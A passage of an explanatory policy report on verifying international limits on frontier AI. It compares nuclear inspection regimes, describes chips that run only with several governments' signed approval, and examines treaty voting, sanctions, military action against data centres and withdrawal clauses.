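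Automation could remove most of the advantages that Scher describes. Once AI systems can do nearly all the research, a secret project needs chips but few human experts, so there are fewer people to interview, deter or recruit as informants. Inspectors would also have to monitor the use of existing models on almost every cluster, since even a small cluster could run them. Scher is uncertain whether governments could verify research limits. He also warns that the same tools could serve political repression. This objection is more serious for research limits than for counting chips, because many of the mechanisms involve watching people.

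### Nuclear inspections

A state that has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operators' records, count and weigh items, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They check whether enough material is missing to matter for a weapon, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. AI inspectors would similarly check whether enough chips are missing to reach a compute threshold.

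The IAEA inspection system's best-known failure was in detecting undeclared work, the task that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first. In the 1980s Iraq accepted inspections of its declared material while it ran a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The programme's full extent became known only after the Gulf War of 1991. In response, the IAEA and its members drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires states to provide more information and lets inspectors visit more places and look for traces of undeclared work. The protocol applies only to states that separately accept it.

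The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent for two rivals inspecting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors visited the sites to confirm the numbers. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country could also make a limited number of short-notice inspections, initially 20 a year. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what came out of the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

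Inspectors at the gates of chip-packaging plants could do a similar job, because AI chips, like missiles, are countable objects that come from a few large factories. But the INF Treaty banned its missiles outright, so a single one was a violation. AI chips are legal and useful, and most treaties would restrict only what people do with them. The halt treaty partly avoids this difficulty by banning clusters above a certain size outside monitored facilities. Inspectors who found one would not need to know what it had computed.

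Ansari also points out that nuclear material, unlike chips, gives off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border. Ansari adds that a destroyed missile is gone, whereas someone can copy a model's weights before deleting them in front of an inspector, and that the nuclear system took decades to build.

Staffing would be another problem. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, notes that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also loses expertise because it usually limits staff to seven years of service. Its 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, but AI inspectors would have to revise theirs continually because the technology changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

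When instruments can't reliably detect violations, states can end up arguing over how many inspections to allow. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites because seismographs could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. The treaty signed that August left underground tests legal. If the instruments used to verify an AI agreement gave frequent false alarms, the parties would have the same argument over how many alarms inspectors could investigate.

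The superpowers later dealt with part of the problem through the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping later arms control agreements. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American and Chinese researchers, calls for the two countries to develop AI verification in a way that both can trust. Companies, non-profits and friendly governments carried out the trials with Gemini and the Amodo and Lucid projects, so this work has not yet been tested against the suspicion that a Chinese inspector would bring to an American data centre, or an American inspector to a Chinese one.

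## Chips that run only with several parties' approval

Multi-party approval is a technical rule that allows an action only after a set number of parties have signed it cryptographically. For example, a data centre's chips might stay idle until four of five governments had approved the job. This would keep a forbidden training run from starting, whereas inspectors can usually report one only after it has begun. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a chip. The most detailed plans come from a three-part 2025 study commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA.

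### Signatures and quorums

A digital signature depends on two linked numbers, called keys. A government keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, such as a licence that lets chip number 4,187 run until 31 March. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If someone changes the date to 30 April, the check fails. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation, as long as the underlying mathematical problem is as hard as believed.

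To require joint approval, the manufacturer stores the public keys of n parties in the chip and sets a quorum, k, the number of valid signatures a licence needs. The chip can check and count the signatures offline. Each licence also needs a serial number or an expiry date, or the chip's owner could reuse an old licence.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, already requires a quorum to use the key that secures the top level of the domain name system. At each of its two American sites, at least three of seven outside volunteers must take part.

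Governments could sign a licence for each job or a single set of rules for every chip. The rules might, for example, block training above a compute threshold until the model passes a safety test. Licensing each job would give governments closer control, but officials would have to process requests constantly. With a set of rules, governments would have to agree only when they wanted to change or renew them.

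### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip. This guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it and could read all data and instructions passing in either direction. It could count operations, encrypt results and sign statements about what the chip had done. Thousands of guarantee processors could exchange signed messages to confirm that a training run had stayed below a threshold, without revealing the exact figure or how the model worked.

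The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor would sit inside a sealed enclosure with sensors. If anyone tried to open it, a circuit would erase the secret keys and could also blow many microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the AI chip. This circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor could be a separate piece of silicon or part of another chip. Laboratories could certify it much as they now certify the hardware modules that protect cryptographic keys.

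Ansari describes an alternative that scatters thousands of tiny licence-checking circuits across the AI chip. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but no single enclosure would protect them. A guarantee processor is easier to protect, but an attacker who defeats it gets past all of the chip's controls at once. The processor may also slow the chip down, since all data has to pass through it, and Ansari found no published estimate of the slowdown.

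### How the parties would change the rules

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. The manufacturer builds their public keys into every guarantee processor, and a new rule set is valid only if every approver signs it. Each rule set expires after a fixed period, for example three months, and a chip that has not received a newer one by then shuts down. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

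Requiring every approver's signature makes it hard for one government to use the system for its own political ends. But the approver least worried about AI then decides how strict the rules are, since no restriction passes without its consent. A larger group is more likely to include a government with little concern about AI, and it takes longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver.

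The parties could instead accept changes by supermajority, with k of n votes required. A state could then block a change alone only if it held more than n − k votes. If it held fewer, the others could vote to slow down the chips or models that its companies use, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

Rule sets need expiry dates because a new rule applies only to the chips that have installed it. Without expiry dates, a government could wait until its rivals had installed stricter rules and keep the old rules on its own chips. The first rule sets might last a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly, and later ones could last longer.

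Extensions create another opportunity to cheat. If an extension needs only one signature, an approver could join the others in signing stricter rules, then secretly extend the old rules for the chips in its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but in a group of three, two approvers could refuse every extension until the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that an approver could not secretly sign two conflicting rule sets. They leave the details to further research.

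If the rules expire and nobody replaces them, the chips could return to a baseline rule set, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, instead of stopping completely. The baseline might permit any computation on a small cluster with a slow network connection. It might also permanently permit some approved work, such as answering questions with a model that the parties had found safe. A hospital could then keep using its AI system while governments argued. Frontier research would still stop, and major states would be unlikely to accept that for long. A baseline would also be very difficult to build into early versions of the hardware.

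The parties may also want to limit what future rule sets can contain. A ban on rules that favour particular states is hard to turn into a precise test that a processor can run. A ratchet, under which each new rule set can only permit more than the last, is easier to test. The parties could get nearly the same effect by making updates optional, because owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. But owners could then refuse repairs to security flaws, and governments could not tighten the rules when they discovered a new danger. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit the period after a major AI accident, when governments could ban all large computing jobs at first and then permit them one type at a time.

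### Choosing a quorum for five key-holders

A higher quorum makes misuse harder but deadlock more likely. Suppose that five parties hold keys and each wrongly withholds its signature from a proper request 5% of the time. Suppose also that an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each party, meaning that the attacker can get its signature on an improper request through hacking, bribery or threats. If each party signs with probability q, the chance that at least k of n parties sign is

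the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parties out of n. For proper requests q is 0.95, and for improper ones it is 0.10.

| Quorum | Proper requests approved | Chance that misuse succeeds | Refusals needed to block a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 0.001% | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.046% | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.86% | 3 |
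| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 41% | 5 |

Requiring all five signatures becomes unreliable when the parties must approve something repeatedly. If they had to renew a rule set every three months, all four renewals in a year would succeed only 36% of the time (0.95^20). With three signatures required, the figure would be 99.5%. This is a good reason to let a majority extend existing rules even if new ones need everyone's consent. For less frequent decisions, requiring four of five signatures is an attractive compromise, since it blocks only about 2% of proper requests and lets misuse succeed less than once in 2,000 attempts.

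The right quorum also depends on the action. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to renew a chip's ordinary operating licence, so that shutting the chip down would require all of them to agree. Using the same rule to approve a dangerous training run would be reckless, as the 41% in the last row shows.

These figures assume that the parties' mistakes and captures are independent, which is unrealistic for governments. Allies may all refuse to sign during the same crisis. If three of the five always acted together, a 3-of-5 rule would give them complete control. The parties might also use signing equipment with the same flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw gives an attacker all five keys. Misuse would then succeed about 1.0% of the time under 5-of-5 and 1.8% under 3-of-5. The stricter rule would be less than twice as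 safe, compared with more than 800 times as safe if captures were independent. Using different equipment for each party could therefore improve security more than raising the quorum.

### Hardware that rival states could trust

Even a well-chosen quorum is useless if the manufacturer has hidden a back door in the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips would be good enough, since companies design them for lower stakes and rush them to market. They prefer an open design that builds on public projects such as OpenTitan and has experts from rival states ask for a reason for every choice. They mention the old suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Reviewers can check someone else's software and circuit logic fairly well, but physical defences are much harder to check, so the rivals may need to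 design a new enclosure together.

If two blocs could not agree on one processor, each device could contain two, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. The device would lock whenever their outputs differed, so a back door in one would not be enough to break the rules. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that everyone trusted, perhaps several nested enclosures from different blocs. Because both processors must agree (a 2-of-2 quorum), a hidden fault in either could still stop the chip.

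Rivals would also have to watch the production of guarantee processors. Factory machines could be locked to the approved design until an international representative authorised a change. Each bloc would keep staff at the site, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Processors would go to testing laboratories, and devices to customers, at random, so that nobody could send a bad batch to a chosen buyer. Aarne and Petrie propose publishing these procedures and rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses in them. Secrecy would add little, because the states most likely to attack the system would help to run it.

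Testers would then examine a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. They would check that the devices disabled themselves when someone tampered with them, and they would take detailed images of at least some of the chips. As with spot checks on computing records, the chance of selecting at least one of n bad devices, if testers select each device with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

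If each device has a 0.1% chance of being selected for testing (p = 0.001) and 1,000 devices are bad (n = 1,000), the chance of catching at least one is 63%. That chance rises to 95% with 3,000 bad devices and falls below 10% with 100. These figures assume that the tests detect every bad device selected. If they detected only half, the 63% would fall to 39%.

Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against an attacker who wants a large secret cluster. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, so sampling offers little protection against that kind of theft. Sampling could also be expensive. Testers would need about 20,000 devices for a stock as large as the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted. If the tests ruined them all, the loss would exceed $600 million at the 2025 price of an H100.

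Checks would have to continue after delivery. Aarne and Petrie concede that early enclosures could not be considered tamper-proof if an owner had unlimited access to them. Inspectors would visit data centres to examine randomly chosen devices. Each device could also log when it was switched off, and the owner would have to explain those periods.

### Locking a trained model

Governments could also require joint approval before a developer releases a finished model, a control known as model locking. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include model locking in their plan for a "pause button" on AI, along with limits on the number of operations a chip will perform and licences that work offline. They acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that need changes to hardware.

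Petrie and colleagues describe a form of encryption that could provide the lock. Combined with a quorum, it might work as follows:

1. Guarantee processors encrypt the weights before the weights leave the chips that trained the model, so the developer never has a readable copy.
2. The developer requests a release and supplies the model's hash, its test results and a list of the chips that would run it.
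3. The parties examine the request and sign it if they agree.
4. When there are enough signatures, the guarantee processors encrypt the weights again so that only the listed chips can decrypt them.

Alternatively, the parties could split the decryption key among themselves with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key is a point on a parabola, and each party's share is a different point on it. Three points determine a parabola, so any three parties can recover the key, while any two learn nothing about it. A thief with a stored copy of the encrypted weights would need three shares to decrypt them, even if the signature check on the chips had a flaw. But whoever combines three shares then has the whole key.

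A locked model could make it easier for rivals to share AI. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading state could give another state permanent, private use of a model on particular chips without letting the recipient copy the model or remove its safeguards. Such a release would be hard to reverse. The lock would also do little to stop a developer from using a dangerous model inside its own data centre before release, unless the rules treated internal use as a release.

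### Cost, readiness and coercion

Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicate processors and enclosures might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, but these numbers are only illustrative. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money, since these features would take years to develop and years more to reach enough data centres. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Most of the millions of AI chips already in use would lack the new hardware, so governments would still need to register and inspect them.

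The chips could enforce only rules that engineers can express as a test. A guarantee processor can count operations, but the danger of a computation often depends on what someone later does with the result. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a program running on the chip could recognise every dangerous computation, so they would combine a few firm rules with evidence that developers share with governments.

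Multi-party approval also gives key-holders a new means of coercion. A government whose signature was essential could threaten to let another country's chips expire, a threat that would grow more serious as hospitals and banks came to depend on AI. In Aarne and Petrie's most worrying case, an approver secretly defeats the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. They also recognise that some people may welcome this leverage, since weaker states could use it to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

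Majority extensions and a baseline set of rules would reduce the danger. Governments could also apply the veto only to chips used for AI research, leaving those that serve customers under more stable rules. A government that could license chips individually might switch off those of its critics, so Aarne and Petrie would keep the technology out of personal devices.

### Signature schemes that engineers can replace

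All of these approvals depend on digital signatures that nobody can forge, and in 2026 AI models found weaknesses in several kinds of cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using its Mythos Preview model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to withstand future quantum computers. Cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, recovering keys and signing messages of the attacker's choice. On a licensed chip, such a message could be a false approval. No system in use was affected, but HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process for new standards (Wetmore, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, 2026).

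In November, Anthropic disclosed an attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a signature standard that NIST has adopted. The attack requires a large quantum computer. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers wrote that it also needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are themselves impractical. They expect the attack to improve but do not know whether it will ever threaten the standard. Otto reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

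Older schemes may be at risk sooner. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the vulnerable schemes, but said that they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

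The scattered licence-checking circuits that Ansari describes use elliptic-curve signatures, with the public keys fixed in the silicon. Anyone who could forge those signatures could produce approvals from all five governments, so the size of the quorum would no longer matter, and engineers could not repair the chips already in data centres. The NSA warned on 2 December that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Otto reports that the agency's advisory treated the ability to replace cryptography as at least as important as its strength.

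A guarantee processor could switch to a new signature scheme through a software update if its designers had left room for one. The update would have to arrive before the old scheme failed, because the processor would use the old scheme to check it. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics. A chip could require two signatures from each approver, one using ML-DSA and one using SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hashes, so that a forger would have to break both. An SLH-DSA signature is at least 7,856 bytes long, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra length hardly matters for a rule set that arrives every three months, but it may be too much for a circuit with fewer than 40,000 transistors.

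Locked models need replaceable encryption too, but replacing it would not protect copies already stolen, because a thief could store the encrypted weights until there was a way to read them. A forged approval, by contrast, works only while chips still accept the old signature scheme.

Anyone who can replace a signature scheme may also be able to replace the approvers' keys, so the parties would probably want any change of scheme to require unanimous consent. They would also need to agree on how quickly to tell one another about new weaknesses, because a key-holder that learned of a practical attack before the rest could forge the others' approvals until the parties changed schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries to the US government, which would probably be a key-holder, and are not publishing their methods.

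## Votes, penalties and withdrawal

A treaty needs voting rules for deciding whether a government has cheated and whether a limit is still necessary, because a licensed chip's check that enough governments have signed an approval doesn't answer either question. The drafts differ on who would vote. A single government's veto can block a new restriction, but it can also block a penalty or keep old limits in force.

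### Who decides

An Executive Council would run the halt treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could admit others. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites and appoint a director-general to head a technical body. It could act only if both members agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

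The other parties would have much less say. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council members agreed on it. Under the ordinary law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. American and Chinese inspectors would also approve medium-sized training runs everywhere, so a German company would need their permission even though the German government had no vote.

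Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers because AI changes quickly and no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers. These are good reasons to let a small group make emergency changes to a threshold, but weaker reasons to let it rewrite the treaty. In their commentary, they describe major revisions as needing substantial support from the parties, but their treaty text does not require it.

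The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* gives the decision to a network of AI safety institutes but contains no voting rule for them, so it is unclear what would happen if the Japanese institute rejected a model that the American one accepted. An institute may also have clearance to examine only its own country's models. The proposal therefore relies on institutes recognising each other's results, which would leave the American institute judging most of the leading models. It is also unclear who would represent China, since the 2025 review found no official national institute there, only five organisations that together did similar work.

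Bodies open to all states usually give each state one vote or decide by consensus. The UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by vote despite American opposition, but most of its resolutions are recommendations that an outvoted government can ignore. Governments find consensus decisions harder to dismiss, but any one government can block them.

### Consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons

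The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty whose five protocols restrict particular weapons. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies had made much use of them. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years.

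Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed in October 2026 that the parties negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries had wanted a draft a year sooner (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted at the United Nations for a resolution on the subject.

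The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters, although some were apparently only open to negotiating a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covered these weapons.

The supporters gave way in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail:

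1. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday, the planned protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
3. Overnight, it turned into "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
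5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions had gone.

The conference ended on Saturday 21 November by giving a group of experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. The parties will decide later whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, thinks its supporters should now pursue one elsewhere.

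Supporters of a ban on landmines left the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus, and concluded their own treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it, but it has led many other countries to destroy their stocks. A treaty on frontier AI would achieve less without the largest powers, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers shows that consensus can produce binding rules, but the major powers gave up little by accepting it and would give up far more under a limit on frontier training.

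### From a query to a finding

Suppose Japan suspects another party to the halt treaty of running 10,000 undeclared H100s. Scher and colleagues' draft sets out this sequence:

| Step | Time allowed | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain | Any party asks, and the suspected state answers |
| Inspection | Access within 24 hours of approval | Council approves by consensus; accuser and accused both approve the inspectors |
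| Finding | No limit | Council, by consensus |
| Penalties | No limit | Council requires more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or calls for sanctions |
| Forcible disruption | Last resort, but sooner in an emergency | Any party acts, and the Council reviews the action |

The five days are half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar reply, but even that may be too long. A cluster of that size could pass the treaty's training limit in 2.3 days and reach more than twice the limit by the time the explanation was due. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the deadline may have to be shorter. Inspectors who came later could still establish a violation, since the undeclared cluster would itself be illegal, but the finished model might be elsewhere by then.

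Inspection is the step most likely to fail. Scher and colleagues modelled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the halt treaty, an inspection requires the agreement of every Council member, and the text does not exclude a member under suspicion. The United States could therefore block a search of an American site and then the finding, and China could do the same for itself or an ally.

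Excluding the accused from the vote would not solve the problem in a council of two, because the accuser would then be the only judge. A larger council could decide by majority, as the IAEA's 35-member board did in 2006 when it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. But the United States and China may refuse to let a majority of other governments judge them, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues gave them a veto. Their draft partly compensates for the veto by letting each country run its own verification effort and giving both everything the technical body learns. Either country could then conclude that the other had cheated, but it could not make that a joint finding.

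The conditional treaty does not specify who would decide whether a government had failed to pause a dangerous model, and it sets out no sequence of penalties.

### Lost benefits and sanctions

When a member is found to have broken a treaty, the mildest penalty is usually to take away a benefit of membership. In April 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, after investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. Losing voting rights probably matters little to a government willing to use such weapons.

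AI agreements could withdraw more valuable benefits, such as the chip imports in Belfield's plan. Scher and colleagues include no separate stage for suspending benefits, but their Council could require a violator to surrender AI hardware. If the violator refused, some government would still have to collect the chips.

The Council could also call for sanctions, which individual governments would then impose. The UN Security Council can make sanctions binding on all states, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them. Binding UN sanctions are therefore a realistic threat to most countries, but not to the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI.

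### Attacks on data centres

As a last resort, the draft halt treaty allows Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take these measures against another party or a non-party without a prior finding by the Council.

Such an attack could start a war. Under the draft, parties are asked not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it, but an outsider would have made no such promise, and a party under attack might break it. If the target had nuclear weapons, the attack could cause a catastrophe of the kind the treaty is supposed to prevent. The attacker could also be wrong, as in 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that inspectors afterwards failed to find.

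The legal basis is doubtful too. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel had described as self-defence.

Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions escalatory, but argue that the treaty would not deter a government that expected to benefit from superintelligence unless other states were prepared to use force. They also argue that states would act against such a threat whether or not a treaty mentioned it. Writing the power into the treaty makes it possible to limit it. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and minimise harm to civilians where practical. The attacker would have to explain publicly what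 it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the operation to change a regime or annex territory.

This reply is more convincing for a small country outside the treaty than for the United States or China. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons. The last example also shows how little time the steps before an attack can take. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day.

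The vetoes make the danger worse between the two Council members. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would have only its own intelligence and a treaty clause that permitted an attack. The Council would review the attack afterwards but could condemn it only with American consent. An inspection procedure that neither country could block would give both less reason to consider force.

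### When the limits would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined how earlier agreements on weapons and the environment handle termination. These agreements include the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None defines when its purpose would be fulfilled. That matters little for a ban on biological weapons, because hardly anyone expects to need such weapons again. Limits on AI would deny people useful technology for as long as they lasted, so governments would want to know in advance what conditions would end them.

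Finke calls such a test a relaxation condition and judges possible conditions mainly by whether meeting them would show a real fall in risk. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but unrelated to safety, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also a weak sign of safety, because any accidents would involve only the weaker models that the treaty allowed. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident deliberately.

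Progress in safety research would be more informative, but it is hard to define in a legal test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had made the first result its condition for relaxing limits would have relaxed them too early.

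Finke recommends writing the conditions later, because nobody can yet write a good one. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions, which would have to address loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

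This gives a government that dislikes the limits a reason to reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the treaty to expire. Finke suggests that agreement among a designated group of parties might be enough, which would help if the reluctant government was not in the group. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, lasts indefinitely. They suggest conditions for lifting it, such as a record over several years of solved problems in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Deadlock in their Council would keep the limits in place even after most experts thought them unnecessary.

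### Withdrawal and notice

A government may also want to leave a treaty before it has achieved its purpose. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally lets a party leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. Most of the agreements that Finke surveyed therefore include an exit clause. Arms control treaties commonly let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the state largely decides for itself whether they have.

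| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan, in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | United States, effective in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year | United States, twice |
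| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | Not in force |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months | Not in force |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how long data centres take to build. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and started building a data centre for them, the parties should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre is 12 months, but one company has completed a frontier facility in about four. Finke uses the shorter figure, which is also shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements covered by an earlier study.

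The calculation assumes a limit about as large as one American data centre's share of a frontier training run. At a much lower limit, such as the halt treaty's 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could use a far smaller building and might finish it sooner. Finke also assumes that the parties could not predict or prevent the outsider's progress. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

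Scher and colleagues' 12-month withdrawal period is meant to protect the parties that stay in the treaty, whereas a four-month period would protect a party that wanted to leave. During the year, the departing state would have to place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the Council, or disable them permanently. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. In effect, withdrawal would not allow a country to resume the work that the treaty forbade. This is consistent with the treaty's aim, but a government that wanted to leave in order to train larger models would have no reason to cooperate.

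### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea's departure from the NPT shows how little a notice period can achieve against such a government. After North Korea accepted IAEA inspections in 1992, the inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused the IAEA's demand for access to two more sites, and on 12 March 1993 it gave three months' notice of withdrawal (Finke's paper mistakenly gives the notice period as six months). After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

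A 1994 deal froze North Korea's plutonium programme but collapsed in late 2002, and North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It blamed American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many parties, including the United States, have never accepted the withdrawal as valid, and others have avoided the question. At a treaty meeting later in 2003, the chairman took custody of North Korea's nameplate so that delegates would not have to rule on its status.

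The IAEA referred North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed wide-ranging sanctions five days later. Neither the sanctions nor the dispute about North Korea's withdrawal notice stopped the weapons programme.

An AI treaty could prevent some of this argument by stating that a suspended notice expires and that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it left. It would be harder to prevent a departing state from keeping its equipment. North Korea left with its reactor and its plutonium plant, and still needed almost four years to test a weapon. A country that left an AI treaty with 10,000 working H100s could exceed its former training limit by the third day.

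## Why states join or refuse

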